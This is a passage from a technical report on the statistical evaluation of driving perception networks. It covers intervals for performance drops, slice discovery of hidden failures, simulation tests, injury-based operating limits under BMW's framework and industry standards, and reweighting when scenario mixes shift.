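With 18 of 30 correct at night and 294 of 300 by day, the ratio is 0.61 and this standard error is 0.149. Multiplying and dividing the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.149), or 1.34, gives an interval of 0.46 to 0.82, which corresponds to a relative drop of 18% to 54%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the night clips, so more daylight clips would hardly narrow the interval.

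For mAP, which has no such formula, the evaluator can resample both sets and recalculate the ratio in every draw. *RAVEN-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of paired aerial videos, resamples this way to find an interval for a difference, rather than subtracting the ends of separate intervals. If the same clips appear in both conditions, each draw must use the same clips for both. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) uses this paired resampling for ratios on medical images.

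Testing the same clips in both conditions can also shrink the interval considerably. Suppose a network gets 80 of 100 clear clips right and 72 of 100 foggy ones. If the clips are different, the drop is 8 points with an interval of −4 to 20. If the foggy clips are the clear ones with fog added, the evaluator can count how many changed. Say 9 went from right to wrong and 1 from wrong to right. The standard error is then

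√(9 + 1 − (9 − 1)²/100) ÷ 100 = 3.1 points,

and the interval is 2 to 14. Unpaired clips would need a sample almost four times as large for the same precision. The separate Wilson intervals, 71% to 87% and 63% to 80%, overlap in either case, so overlap alone doesn't show that fog had no effect.

Pairing helps because clips that are hard in both conditions cancel out. A network that scores 98% in clear weather has few such clips, so pairing helps it less. If 9 clips in 100 again went from right to wrong and 1 went from wrong to right, detecting the drop from 98% to 90% would need about 115 clips with pairing, compared with 135 without it.

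### Testing fifty scenarios at once

If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one rises from 64% for the 20 independent tests in the earlier example to 92% for 50. A network that performs equally well in all 50 scenarios will, on average, appear to do worse in 2.5 of them.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 50 tests each scenario is tested at 0.1%. Detecting a drop from 98% to 90% then takes about 290 clips per condition instead of 135. Holm's method is always at least as sensitive as Bonferroni's. It sorts the p-values (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no drop), compares the smallest with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Both methods are stricter than necessary when results tend to rise and fall together. For these cases,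 Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method if there are at least 30 items. It uses resampling to account for the correlation.

A stricter test also misses more real drops in performance. This makes it a poor way to choose scenarios for further testing, because a miss could leave a dangerous failure in place, while a false alarm only adds some clips to test. A team could use a lenient test to choose the scenarios, then apply a strict one to new clips before publishing a claim.

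Safety claims that rely on several test results also need a correction. Patel and Jung point out that one has to divide the permitted chance of error among the results. Showing a failure rate below 1% in one scenario takes 299 independent trials without a failure. If the claim covers 50 scenarios, each one needs 688 such trials.

A related error affects the worst-scenario score. If the true accuracy is 90% in all 50 scenarios and each has 30 clips, the lowest observed score will average about 76%, although no scenario is worse than any other. A team that reports this score as the worst-case accuracy would understate the true figure by about 14 points. Correcting the p-values doesn't fix this, but scoring the lowest-scoring scenario again on clips that weren't used to select it does. In this example, the new score would average 90%.

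### Two findings from small samples

Mahin and colleagues name buses as the class most sensitive to weather but give no uncertainty intervals. The fog images contain only 23 buses, so detecting one more or one fewer changes bus recall by over 4 points. At night, the condition with the largest losses, trucks lost more AP than buses in three of the five detectors, which contradicts the claim.

YOLOv8n found 5 of the 57 buses at night, which gives a Wilson interval of 4% to 19% for recall, compared with 49% recall in clear weather. It found 5 of the 22 trucks at night, an interval of 10% to 43%, compared with 50% in clear weather. If each bus and truck counts as independent, both drops are larger than chance would explain, but the ranking of the two classes remains uncertain. The same vehicle may appear in several images, which would make the intervals too narrow.

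The claim has better support in rain, where the sample includes 200 buses and every detector's performance dropped more on buses than on any other class. But a larger sample doesn't remove the effect of switching datasets.

*When and How Severely* is more careful with its noise threshold for nudging right, which is based on seven clips. It labels the result a pilot finding, calls the interval "uninformative" and recommends a repeat with at least 30 clips. A single clip whose error rose by 7.9 metres would account for the whole 1.13-metre rise in average error at the highest noise level, even if the other six didn't change. Thirty clips may also be too few, since the interval for lane keeping, which has 213 clips, covers every noise level tested.

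### Borrowing information from other scenarios

An evaluator with ten clips of a scenario can use the scores from other scenarios to improve the estimate. *SureMap* (2024) sets out the trade-off. Separate averages are unbiased but can be far off for small groups, while one average for everyone varies little but is wrong for any group that differs from the rest. Partial pooling, which statisticians usually carry out with a hierarchical model, takes a weighted average of the two:

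estimate = w × own score + (1 − w) × overall average, with w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²),

where τ is the spread of true scores between scenarios and s is the standard error of the scenario's own score. Suppose the overall average is 90% and τ is 5 points. A scenario with ten clips has an s of about 9.5 points, so w is 0.22. If the network gets six of the ten right, the pooled estimate is 0.22 × 60 + 0.78 × 90, or about 83%. With 100 clips and the same 60%, it would be 68%.

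Pooling usually reduces the average error over all scenarios, which is the goal of the estimators in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024). But an estimator can do well on average and badly on the one scenario that differs from the rest. If the network's true accuracy there is 60%, it falls 30 points short of the average, and the pooled figure hides 23 of those points. Pooling pulls the estimates for scenarios with the fewest clips most strongly towards the average, and these are often the scenarios that safety engineers worry about. A report should therefore print the raw count, six of ten, beside any pooled figure.

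Regression can borrow information more selectively. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. For driving, a simple regression might estimate the score for rain at night from the separate effects of rain and darkness. If accuracy is 98% on clear days, 94% on rainy days and 90% on clear nights, subtracting both losses from 98% gives a prediction of 86% for rainy nights. This prediction leaves out any extra difficulty from the combination, such as headlights reflected on a wet road, unless the model includes a term for it and has enough clips to estimate that term. *Model-based metrics* (2021) warns that models of this kind can be wrongly specified and can make it harder to estimate gaps between groups, which include the drop in performance from one driving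 scenario to another.

### Getting more from a few labels

When a team has plenty of footage of a scenario but few reliable labels, it can use prediction-powered inference, which combines a small number of human labels with automatic ones. Suppose an automatic checker marks a network correct on 85% of 1,000 night clips. People then check a random 50 of those clips and mark the network correct on 80% of them, while the checker marks it correct on 88%. The checker overestimates accuracy by 8 points in that sample, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 clips is 85 − 8 = 77%.

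The gain depends on how closely the checker agrees with people. Arawjo gives a formula for a refined version of the method, under which a squared correlation of 0.4 would make the 50 human labels as informative as about 81. Below 0.2, Arawjo considers the checker too poor to use. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) extends the approach to many estimates at once, which would suit a long list of scenarios, and it remains valid even when the tasks differ. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes how to use labels from outside the groups of interest by giving more weight to examples that resemble those groups.

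Another method, in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025), reduced the error of performance estimates for groups of hospital patients by a factor of 2.4 to 5.3, compared with using the labelled data alone. It is unclear how well this would carry over to driving. None of these methods can replace missing footage. If only 30 foggy night clips exist and people have labelled them all, the methods won't improve the estimate.

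### Collecting rare cases on purpose

A team that needs more footage can stage the scenario. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW validated a system that drives in motorway traffic jams. In their worked example, a vehicle from the next lane partly blocks the car's path. This happens about once in 50 hours of driving, so recording 1,000 encounters on the road would take about 50,000 hours. They instead re-enact the scenario 1,000 times on a test track, with positions, angles and speeds drawn at random from their distribution in fleet data.

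Three sensors miss the vehicle 0, 1 and 2 times. The framework estimates each failure rate as (failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2), which gives about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%, so even a sensor with no recorded failures gets a rate above zero. (The paper misprints these rates as ten times smaller.) If the car brakes when any two sensors detect the vehicle, and the sensors fail independently, the combined failure rate is about 1 in 91,000. Testing the whole system without using its structure would take roughly 100,000 successful stops to support that figure. This reduction in testing disappears if one cause affects several sensors, and Werling and colleagues warn that radar and LiDAR can both struggle with stationary objects.

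Staging a scenario makes it far more common in the test than on the road, so any overall figure needs reweighting. Werling and colleagues multiply the simulated risk of injury per encounter by the rate at which encounters happen. Importance sampling, which they mention for expensive simulations, does this for individual runs. The evaluator chooses difficult cases more often than they occur and gives each result the weight

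share in operation ÷ share in the test.

Suppose foggy nights make up 1% of a car's encounters with pedestrians but half of 1,000 simulated ones. A foggy encounter then has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, and any other has a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. If the car fails in 40 of the 500 foggy runs and 1 of the 500 others, the estimated overall failure rate is

(40 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) ÷ 1,000 = 0.28%,

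compared with 4.1% without weights. The single ordinary failure contributes more than twice as much as the 40 foggy ones together, so the overall estimate is still very uncertain. The test is much more informative about foggy nights, where the failure rate is 8% with an interval of 6% to 11%.

That 8% does not need to be weighted by how often foggy nights occur, but it depends on the fog the engineer chose. If half the foggy runs had a visibility below 50 metres but only a tenth of real foggy nights do, those runs should be weighted by 0.2 and the rest by 1.8. Calculating these weights requires a reliable estimate of how often such dense fog occurs, but for a rare condition that frequency may be as uncertain as the failure rate.

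## Finding failures that the scenario list misses

A scenario's score can hide a failure, as the earlier night score hid the trouble on unlit roads, and an engineer can't split a scenario by a condition that nobody has listed. Suppose a pedestrian detector gets 90% of night clips right on lit streets but only 30% at unlit crossings. If unlit crossings make up 5% of the night clips, the night score is

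0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 30 = 87%.

A team that requires 85% at night would accept this detector. Its score would fall below 85% only if unlit crossings made up more than 8.3% of the night clips.

Individual errors can reveal a scenario that the list misses. In 400 night clips, the detector makes 38 errors in the 380 clips of lit streets and 14 in the 20 clips of unlit crossings. The crossings therefore produce 27% of the errors from 5% of the clips. If "unlit crossing" is not on the scenario list, this clustering is the main clue that it should be added.

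### How slice discovery works

Slice discovery is an automatic search for groups of similar images on which a network does badly. A full search has six steps:

1. Run the network on labelled test images and mark each image, or each object in it, as right or wrong.
2. Represent each image as a vector (a long list of numbers), so that similar images have vectors close together. The vectors often come from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.
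3. Group the images by both the similarity of their vectors and the network's errors.
4. Describe each high-error group in words, such as "crossings without street lights".
5. Collect new images that fit the description, whether or not the network gets them right.
6. Score the network on the new images and compare the result with its usual score.

The early methods mostly covered the first four steps. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. Spotlight (2022) groups images by the tested network's own internal vectors and leaves the description to a person. DOMINO (2022) and SVM-FD (2023) use CLIP vectors and generate descriptions automatically.

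### How often the groups prove real

A group of images can have a high error rate and look coherent without pointing to a real weakness. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* They showed 15 participants groups of images from DOMINO and another method, PlaneSpot, and asked them to describe where they thought an object detector was failing in each group. The researchers then found up to 40 new images matching each description and measured the detector's accuracy on them.

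Participants were right more often with these groups than with random collections of errors, so the methods help. But the number of images in a group that matched a description did not predict whether the description was correct. Different people also often described the same group differently. Even if a group contains twenty misread images of snowy stop signs, snow may not be the problem, because the detector may read most other snowy stop signs correctly.

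This finding makes sample images, a common kind of evidence, less convincing. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), for example, applies its method to pedestrians in BDD100K and presents sample images to show that the groups are coherent. A coherent group is easier to describe, but the description still needs testing.

Benchmarks with known groups give a more direct measure. The usual score is Precision@10, which *CB-SLICE* (2026) defines. For each known group, the evaluator takes the ten most typical images from every discovered group and records the highest share that belong to the known group. The score is the average of these shares over the known groups. Since only the best match counts, also returning hundreds of false groups does not lower a method's score.

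*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports false groups. Its method, developed at Apple, starts with descriptions instead of clusters. A language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as a bicycle lying on the ground, and adds others based on captions of the test images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each condition. The method keeps a condition if errors become more frequent as the fit improves.

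They tested it on about 12,000 images, of which 3,769 come from KITTI, a driving dataset, and the rest show everyday scenes and faces. Three researchers had examined the errors of four detectors and defined 21 groups, including bicycles partly hidden by a person and dumpsters that look like trucks. GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for *HiBug2* (2025), which searches combinations of tags. The difference in false groups was much larger:

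| Method | Groups returned | Share that matched a known group | Known groups found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 102 | 74% | 90% |
| HiBug2 | 3,666 | 36% | 71% |

An engineer would have about 27 false leads to check with GH-ESD and more than 2,300 with HiBug2.

The 74% is probably optimistic for ordinary test data. Zhang and colleagues corrected every error in the detectors' output that fell outside the 21 groups, which removed stray errors that could mislead a search. They also used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to propose conditions for GH-ESD and to judge whether a group matched.

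Retraining gives some independent support. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector with extra weight on bicycles partly hidden by a person, and its mAP for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary retraining on all the bicycle images raised it only to 28.6.

### Missed pedestrians in driving data

Gannamaneni and colleagues look for failures only among attributes that a safety engineer has listed in advance. CLIP labels each pedestrian by age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and blur, and some datasets supply occlusion (how much of the person is hidden). A program then checks every attribute and every pair of attributes for high error rates. This can uncover an unexpected combination of listed attributes, but not a failure linked to an attribute missing from the list.

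CLIP makes labelling errors, which shrink the differences between groups. The researchers therefore check 60 images per attribute by hand and correct the error rate:

corrected error = [a × q − b × (1 − p)] ÷ (p + q − 1).

Here a is the error rate among pedestrians with the label and b is the rate among those without it, while p and q are the shares of these two groups that CLIP sorted correctly. If a is 20%, b is 8%, p is 0.70 and q is 0.95, the corrected error is 25.5%. The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true. A blurred pedestrian, for instance, could confuse both.

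The test of the method used 202,599 photographs of faces with human labels for 40 attributes. The network sometimes failed to classify a face as a person, especially if the person wore a hat. The method's seven top-ranked groups included the six worst groups according to the human labels. The correction overestimated the error in six of the seven, in one case giving 69% instead of 51%, whereas the uncorrected figures were too low in all seven. An overestimate is the safer mistake when choosing what to test next, but neither the corrected nor the uncorrected figures should go into a safety report as measured losses.

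On BDD100K, the worst of the five top-ranked groups for a Faster R-CNN detector contained 14% of the pedestrians. The detector missed 22% of the pedestrians in this group, compared with about 6% of all pedestrians, so the group accounts for more than half of all the misses. On Cityscapes, a segmentation network missed 10% of the pedestrians in its worst group, compared with 1.5% overall. These rates exclude pedestrians who appear small in the image, because size would otherwise have dominated the search.

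The top groups in both datasets often involved occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour. This could indicate a serious bias, but the manual check found that only about 55% of the Cityscapes pedestrians whom CLIP labelled dark-skinned actually were. Some of the others may have been in shadow. The researchers also measured the error rates on the same images they had searched, so these groups still need to be confirmed on new images.

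### Searching combinations in simulation

A search of recorded images can't find failures in situations that nobody recorded, but a simulator can create these situations, including combinations too rare or dangerous to film. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, the 972-scenario study of stop signs, uses the CARLA simulator to test every combination of its weather, light and obstruction settings. Cloud, rain and fog each go up to 67%, and the lowest of the three sun heights is below the horizon. The sign is either fully visible or affected by one of three arrangements of parked vehicles.

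In each scenario, a car approaches the stop sign at 30 mph. Five detectors each give a confidence that the sign is present, and the study calculates the mean and standard deviation of the five values at each distance. The detectors pass if their mean confidence reaches 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and then stays at or above 0.75.

The study measures sensitivity by the standard deviation of the detectors' confidence, on the reasoning that detectors disagree more as conditions become harder. The standard deviation was highest in dense fog with the sun below the horizon. However, it can miss cases where every detector fails. If three detectors have a confidence of 0.9 and two have 0, the standard deviation is 0.44, but if all five miss the sign, it is zero. The study therefore treats low disagreement combined with low confidence as a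 failure of the whole group.

The paper describes individual failures but doesn't give the number of failures among the 972 scenarios. The table shows four of these failures, followed by three from a second set of 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction.

| Weather and light | Problem with the sign | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which confidence finally passes 0.75 |
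|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | Ambulance in front | About 0 | 13.6 m |
| Heavy rain, night | Ambulance in front | About 0 | 12.6 m |
| Heavy rain, some cloud, day | Ambulance in front | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Cloud, rain and fog, night | Ambulance in front | About 0 | 11–12 m |
| Extreme rain, fog, low sun | Tree in front | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Clear, high sun | Altered colour and texture | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Dense fog, low sun | Altered colour and texture | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

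The ambulance is the main cause of the failures in the first four rows, although the paper attributes several of the failures in the table to combinations of bad weather and occlusion. On a clear day, the ambulance alone delays detection to 13.6 metres, and bad weather delays it by only another one to three metres. A per-weather table would not show this problem, because it would average these runs with those in which the sign was fully visible.

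The pass mark is also too lenient in rain. The study's formula gives a stopping distance at this speed of about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet, but the study uses the dry distance in every scenario.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because adding one more three-level factor would triple the 972 scenarios. An adaptive search uses earlier results to choose the next run. Bernhard (2024) used this approach in *Adaptive scenario selection for simulative testing of perception functions in automated driving* to test a pedestrian detector linked to emergency braking. One version fits a simple statistical model to completed runs and uses it to predict which untested ones are most likely to fail, so the simulator can concentrate on those. Bernhard reports that adaptive testing found failures efficiently and that retraining on them improved the detector. Because such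 a search favours difficult cases, the share of runs that fail doesn't estimate the failure rate on the road.

### Factors that limit detection

Some failures depend on a quantity that no scenario label records, such as how clearly a pedestrian's outline stands out. *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues, 2022) examines 21 such factors, in work done at Volkswagen. The factors include distance, occlusion, contrast, crowding and "boundary edge strength", which is low when, for example, someone in a black jacket stands in front of a dark building.

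For each factor, the researchers used local regression to fit a curve of recall, estimating recall at each value mainly from pedestrians with similar values. They compared this curve with the number of images at each value, because if recall falls only where images are scarce, the cause may be too little training data. They called a factor performance-limiting only if recall varied with the factor itself rather than with the amount of data.

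Bayzidi and colleagues tested six networks on synthetic images and five of them on CityPersons, a set of real street images. Nine factors met the criterion, and occlusion had the strongest effect. The others were distance, height in the image, crowding, fog, road wetness and three measures of edge strength. Brightness and contrast did not qualify, but they recommend testing the rejected factors again with more balanced training data.

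Occlusion and contrast had similar correlations with recall in the synthetic and real images. The correlations differed more for overall edge strength, the brightness of the pedestrian and the difference in contrast between pedestrian and background. A synthetic test therefore seems more trustworthy for occlusion than for lighting. However, the networks for real images had first trained on the synthetic ones, which could have made the results more alike. Fog and wetness measurements were available only for the synthetic images, so the study could not check those two factors against real ones.

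Looking at one factor at a time can also suggest the wrong cause. Suppose a detector finds 90% of fully visible pedestrians and 50% of partly hidden ones, whatever their distance. If 20% of near pedestrians and 60% of far ones are partly hidden, recall is 82% for near pedestrians and 66% for far ones. Distance appears to lower recall by 16 points, although it has no effect of its own. A regression that includes both factors can separate their effects if the data contains enough near pedestrians who are partly hidden and far ones who are fully visible.

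### Confirming a failure on fresh data

At a 5% false-alarm rate, a search over 3,666 groups would flag about 183 by chance. Corrections for multiple tests reduce this number, and Zhang and colleagues report that their method worked about as well with such a correction. But a correction can't fix a test if the errors were used to choose which images went into the group.

*VISLIX* (2025), an interactive tool for slice discovery, shows how choosing a group of images after seeing the errors can exaggerate a failure. An expert who suspected that snow was harming a car detector searched for cars in snow, then adjusted a slider until the group included 5 false detections and 8 missed cars. Recall in that group was 27%, so the detector found only 3 of 11 cars. The 95% Wilson interval is 10% to 57%, and even that is too favourable to the snow explanation because the expert could see the errors when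 choosing the cut-off.

Fresh data avoids this problem. In the night example, the team would write down the description "unlit crossings" and collect 50 new clips that fit it, without looking at the detector's output. If the detector fails on 33 of them, the failure rate is 66%, with an interval of 52% to 78%, and the weakness is real. If it fails on 6, the rate is 12%, about the same as for night clips overall. In that case, either the original group was a coincidence or its failures had a cause other than unlit crossings. Setting aside half of the original clips before the search takes less work, but both halves may share the same streets and camera.

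If a group has no obvious name, the team can still assign new clips to it by their vectors and check whether the error rate stays high, which would confirm the weakness without explaining it. To look for the cause, the team can recreate one failure in a simulator and change one feature at a time. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) designed Scenic, a programming language for this kind of test. They started with a single image that a car detector got wrong, traced the error to a gap in the training data and improved the detector by replacing some of that data.

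A simulator's own graphics can also cause failures. The stop-sign study acknowledges that CARLA's images are not photorealistic and that its weather is simplified. In one failure that the study attributes to glare, the sun is 10 degrees below the horizon, where a real sun couldn't shine into the camera. The study treats the same angle as night in its first set of scenarios. Another of its obstructions is a low-resolution model of a stop sign.

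The researchers also tested a real car, with a person partly blocking the sign. At 25 mph, the detectors' confidence was almost zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and didn't pass 0.75 until about 13 metres. At 10 mph, confidence dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 metres from the sign, then recovered. These two runs support the finding that occlusion delays detection, but not the findings about fog or glare. A simple way to check the most frequent failure in the table would be to park a real ambulance in front of a sign on a test track.

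## Setting operating limits and revising them after deployment

A table of losses per scenario doesn't settle where a car may drive. A 40-point drop may be tolerable in a condition that hardly ever occurs and in which radar catches most of the misses. An 8-point drop may be too much in a condition that cars meet every night. To set a limit, a developer has to convert each score into expected harm. For hazards that arise suddenly, Werling and colleagues do this in BMW's safety framework with the formula

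injury rate = encounters per hour × P(wrong reaction) × P(collision) × P(injury),

where each probability assumes that the preceding event has happened. For situations that last, such as following a lorry, they replace the first two factors with the share of driving time spent in the situation and the number of wrong reactions per hour there.

The network's score affects only the second factor, and only in part, because the car may still react correctly if another sensor detects what the network missed.

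### A larger drop with less risk

Take a pedestrian detector that scores 98% in clear daylight, with these invented figures for two scenarios:

| | Dense fog | Unlit road at night |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 58% | 90% |
| Absolute drop | 40 points | 8 points |
| Encounters per million hours | 20 | 1,000 |
| Share of the detector's misses that other sensors also miss | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of a serious injury after such a miss | 10% | 30% |
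| Serious injuries per million hours | 0.084 | 1.5 |

The injury rate is 20 × 0.42 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.084 in fog and 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5 on the unlit road at night. The rate is about 18 times as high on the unlit road, even though the performance drop is five times as large in fog.

The same calculation gives a limit for each scenario if the developer first fixes how much harm the scenario may cause:

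highest acceptable miss rate = injury budget ÷ (encounters × share also missed × chance of injury).

If each scenario is limited to 0.1 serious injuries per million hours, the detector can miss up to 50% of pedestrians in fog but only 0.67% on unlit roads. It meets the limit in fog but not on unlit roads, where even its daylight score of 98% would be too low. Under a rule that allowed a drop of at most 10 points, it would have failed in fog and passed on unlit roads.

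It is easy to misestimate the share of the camera's misses that other sensors also miss. A radar that detects 90% of all pedestrians may detect a much smaller share of those the camera missed, so the developer has to measure the radar's performance on those pedestrians. If dense fog also blinds the LiDAR and the share missed by the other sensors rises from 10% to 60%, the injury rate in fog rises to 0.50, five times the budget.

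The limit also has to allow for uncertainty in the score. If the 58% in fog comes from 29 correct answers in 50 clips, its 95% interval runs from 44% to 71%, so the test hasn't shown that the detector meets the 50% limit. Showing a miss rate below 0.67% on unlit roads would take about 450 independent encounters without a miss.

Werling and colleagues derive the total budget from human driving. The system has to cause fewer injuries per hour than people do in the same conditions, with an additional safety factor. In their example, which uses simplified numbers, people cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, or a combined 0.15 per million hours. The total risk from all scenarios has to stay below that rate. The developer decides how to divide the budget among the scenarios.

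### What the standards ask for

According to Werling and colleagues, ISO 21448, the standard on insufficient performance, treats development as a loop that continues after release, with monitoring in the field. For cars that let the driver look away from the road, the standard suggests breaking an overall risk limit down into performance requirements that engineers can test on each component. Werling and colleagues find the standard vague on how to do this and say it only mentions the statistical methods needed.

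ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 21448, and the older standard for hardware and software faults, to machine learning. It takes a target error rate for the network as given. According to Werling and colleagues, neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor ISO 21448 gives a developer the 50% limit for fog or prescribes a way to calculate it. Their reading is not neutral, because they are presenting a framework meant to fill this gap.

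The gap matters less when a driver supervises the car, because the driver can correct many failures. For a lane-keeping system with limited steering force, a suggested target is one failure per 1,000 hours, which a field test can check directly.

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (version 4.0, 2026) sets a more definite standard. In reasonably foreseeable situations, the car must avoid collisions at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver, who is skilled, obeys the law and always pays attention. A simulation of this driver determines which collisions are avoidable.

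The framework applies this criterion to the whole system, after the software has combined the data from all the sensors. Evaluators take a traffic hazard, such as a vehicle cutting in, and add fog, glare or another disturbance to perception. The system passes if the car still avoids every collision that the careful driver would avoid, so it can pass with a 40-point drop in camera detection or fail with a 2-point drop.

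The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association also says that developers can set the severity of disturbances using legal limits, such as closing roads when visibility falls below 50 metres, or statistical records of rainfall, brightness and the height of the sun. A developer looking for a failure threshold can use these to decide how far to test. For example, a car whose ODD includes fog should be able to cope with visibility as low as 50 metres.

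The manufacturer still chooses the ODD. Under the framework, a car should drive stably on motorways in crosswinds below 10 m/s, but if it loses control at 5 m/s, the manufacturer has to declare that speed as a boundary of the ODD. The manufacturer can therefore meet the criterion either by improving the car or by restricting the conditions in which it drives. The car has to detect whether it is still within its ODD and have a plan for leaving it, and the manufacturer has to explain the limits to users. The framework sets no minimum score for an individual detector. It also leaves out hazards that are only starting to develop, such as a badly secured load on the lorry ahead, because it treats anticipation as something manufacturers compete on.

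### When a scenario misses its limit

The quickest remedy is to exclude the condition from the ODD. Werling and colleagues' example traffic-jam system hands control back to the driver in rain. This only works if the car recognises rain reliably and early enough. Excluding a condition can also make the budget for the remaining conditions stricter, because people crash more often in bad conditions. Suppose 50 of the 150 serious injuries and deaths in the human benchmark happened during 50 million hours of rain. Without those hours, the benchmark falls from 0.15 to about 0.105 per million hours, and the system has to beat the lower figure.

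Driving more slowly keeps the condition within the ODD. In the earlier wet-road example, the car could detect an obstacle at 30 metres but needed 38 metres to stop from 50 km/h. With the same one-second reaction time and braking of 4 m/s², it can stop within 30 metres if it is travelling at 12 m/s, or about 43 km/h.

A general speed limit isn't always the best choice. Werling and colleagues simulated a vehicle from the next lane partly blocking the car's path, and found a severe or fatal injury in about 56 of every million encounters. At one encounter per 50 hours, this gives 1.12 such injuries per million hours, more than seven times their human benchmark for all scenarios combined. The main cause was the car's own speed, which delayed its sensors' detection of the other vehicle and increased its braking distance.

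They rejected a lower top speed because it would have made the system available too rarely. They also kept the filter that delays each detection, because it prevents false braking. Their fleet data showed that the intruding vehicles came out of congested lanes, so they limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. The limit restricts the car only when the neighbouring lane is slow, which is when the hazard arises.

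If the network itself is the problem, the team can add training data for the failed scenario and retrain it. But because the same network handles every other scenario, retraining can also undo a skill it already had. In Bulat and colleagues' test, the warehouse robot lost the ability to stop at blocked gaps after retraining.

An additional sensor helps if it fails at different times from the existing ones. If two independent sensors each miss 10% of pedestrians and either can make the car brake, the combined miss rate is 1%. However, the car then also brakes for false detections from either sensor. Werling and colleagues warn that reducing the risk in one critical scenario can cause more false reactions over the whole drive.

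After any of these changes, the team has to retest all scenarios, including those that passed. Even a lower speed, which doesn't alter the network, changes what the car encounters because more vehicles overtake it and cut in ahead. Repeating all the tests on public roads would be impractical. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association cites an estimate that demonstrating safety by driving alone would take about 11 billion miles, and similar testing would have to follow each modification. Retesting takes much less effort with a stored set of scenarios.

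### When the scenario mix changes

A car that meets its limits at release may later drive in different conditions, for example because its owner moves or winter begins. In the first example, a network that scored 98% on ordinary frames and 60% on rare ones had an aggregate score of 96.86%. If the share of rare frames rises from 3% to 30%, the aggregate falls by more than 10 points, to 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 60 = 86.6%, although the network is no worse in either scenario.

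To separate this effect from a real change in the network's performance, let w and a be the old share and score of a scenario, and w′ and a′ the new ones. Then

change in aggregate = sum of (w′ − w) × a + sum of w′ × (a′ − a).

The first sum is the effect of the change in the mix of scenarios, and the second is the effect of changes within scenarios. Here the first is −0.27 × 98 + 0.27 × 60 = −10.26 points, and the second is zero.

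Suppose a software update also lowers the ordinary score to 97% and raises the rare score to 65%. The aggregate is then 87.4%, which is 9.46 points below the original. The change in scenario mix still accounts for −10.26 points, and the score changes within scenarios add 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 5 = +0.8 points.

The split depends on which shares the evaluator uses. With the old shares, the same update has an effect of 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 5 = −0.82 points, and the change in mix accounts for the other −8.64. With the average of the old and new shares, the effect of the update is almost exactly zero. Each split is valid, because the update helps on the current mix of driving but would have hurt on the old one. The new shares are relevant for a decision about the current fleet.

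The limits also change when the mix of driving scenarios changes. If the fog encounters in the earlier example became ten times as common, the highest acceptable miss rate would fall from 50% to 5%, and the detector's 58% score would no longer be sufficient.

Multiplying old scores by new shares requires no new test images, but it assumes that the score within each scenario has stayed the same. That assumption fails if the camera ages, the software changes, or the mix of conditions within a scenario shifts. The network in the earlier night example got 95% right on lit streets and 50% on unlit roads. If unlit roads rise from 10% to 50% of night driving, the true night score falls from 90.5% to 72.5%, but an evaluator who has only the old night score would still use 90.5%.

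Reweighting can't supply a score for a condition missing from the old test, and giving a small sample more weight makes the aggregate score less certain. Suppose the 60% for rare frames comes from 18 of 30 independent examples, with an interval of 42% to 75%. Across that interval, the aggregate varies by about 1 point if rare frames make up 3% of the total, and by about 10 points if they make up 30%.

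### Estimating performance without new labels

Reweighting also requires the new scenario shares, which a developer may not know if the cars don't record and label what they see. Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023), in *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, use the network's own neurons instead. "Covariate shift" means that the inputs change in frequency while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Their method has six steps:

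1. Choose a layer of the network, and calculate the lowest and highest values that its neurons can take.
2. Divide this range into bins of equal width.
3. During operation, count how often each neuron's value falls into each bin.
4. Make the same counts for the labelled test images.
5. Remove as few test images as possible until, for every neuron and every bin, the share in operation and the share in the remaining test set differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.
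6. Score the network on the remaining images.

The vehicle only has to store counts, so nobody needs to collect or label its images. The fifth step is the hardest because removing an image can correct the counts for one neuron and make them wrong for another. The method therefore gives each removable image a variable that is 1 if the image is removed and 0 if it is kept, and a solver finds the smallest set to remove.

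This approach can discard a lot of data. If a test set of 10,000 images contains 300 rare ones, raising their share to 30% means keeping all 300 and only 700 of the others. The estimate is then based on 1,000 images, whereas reweighting would use all 10,000.

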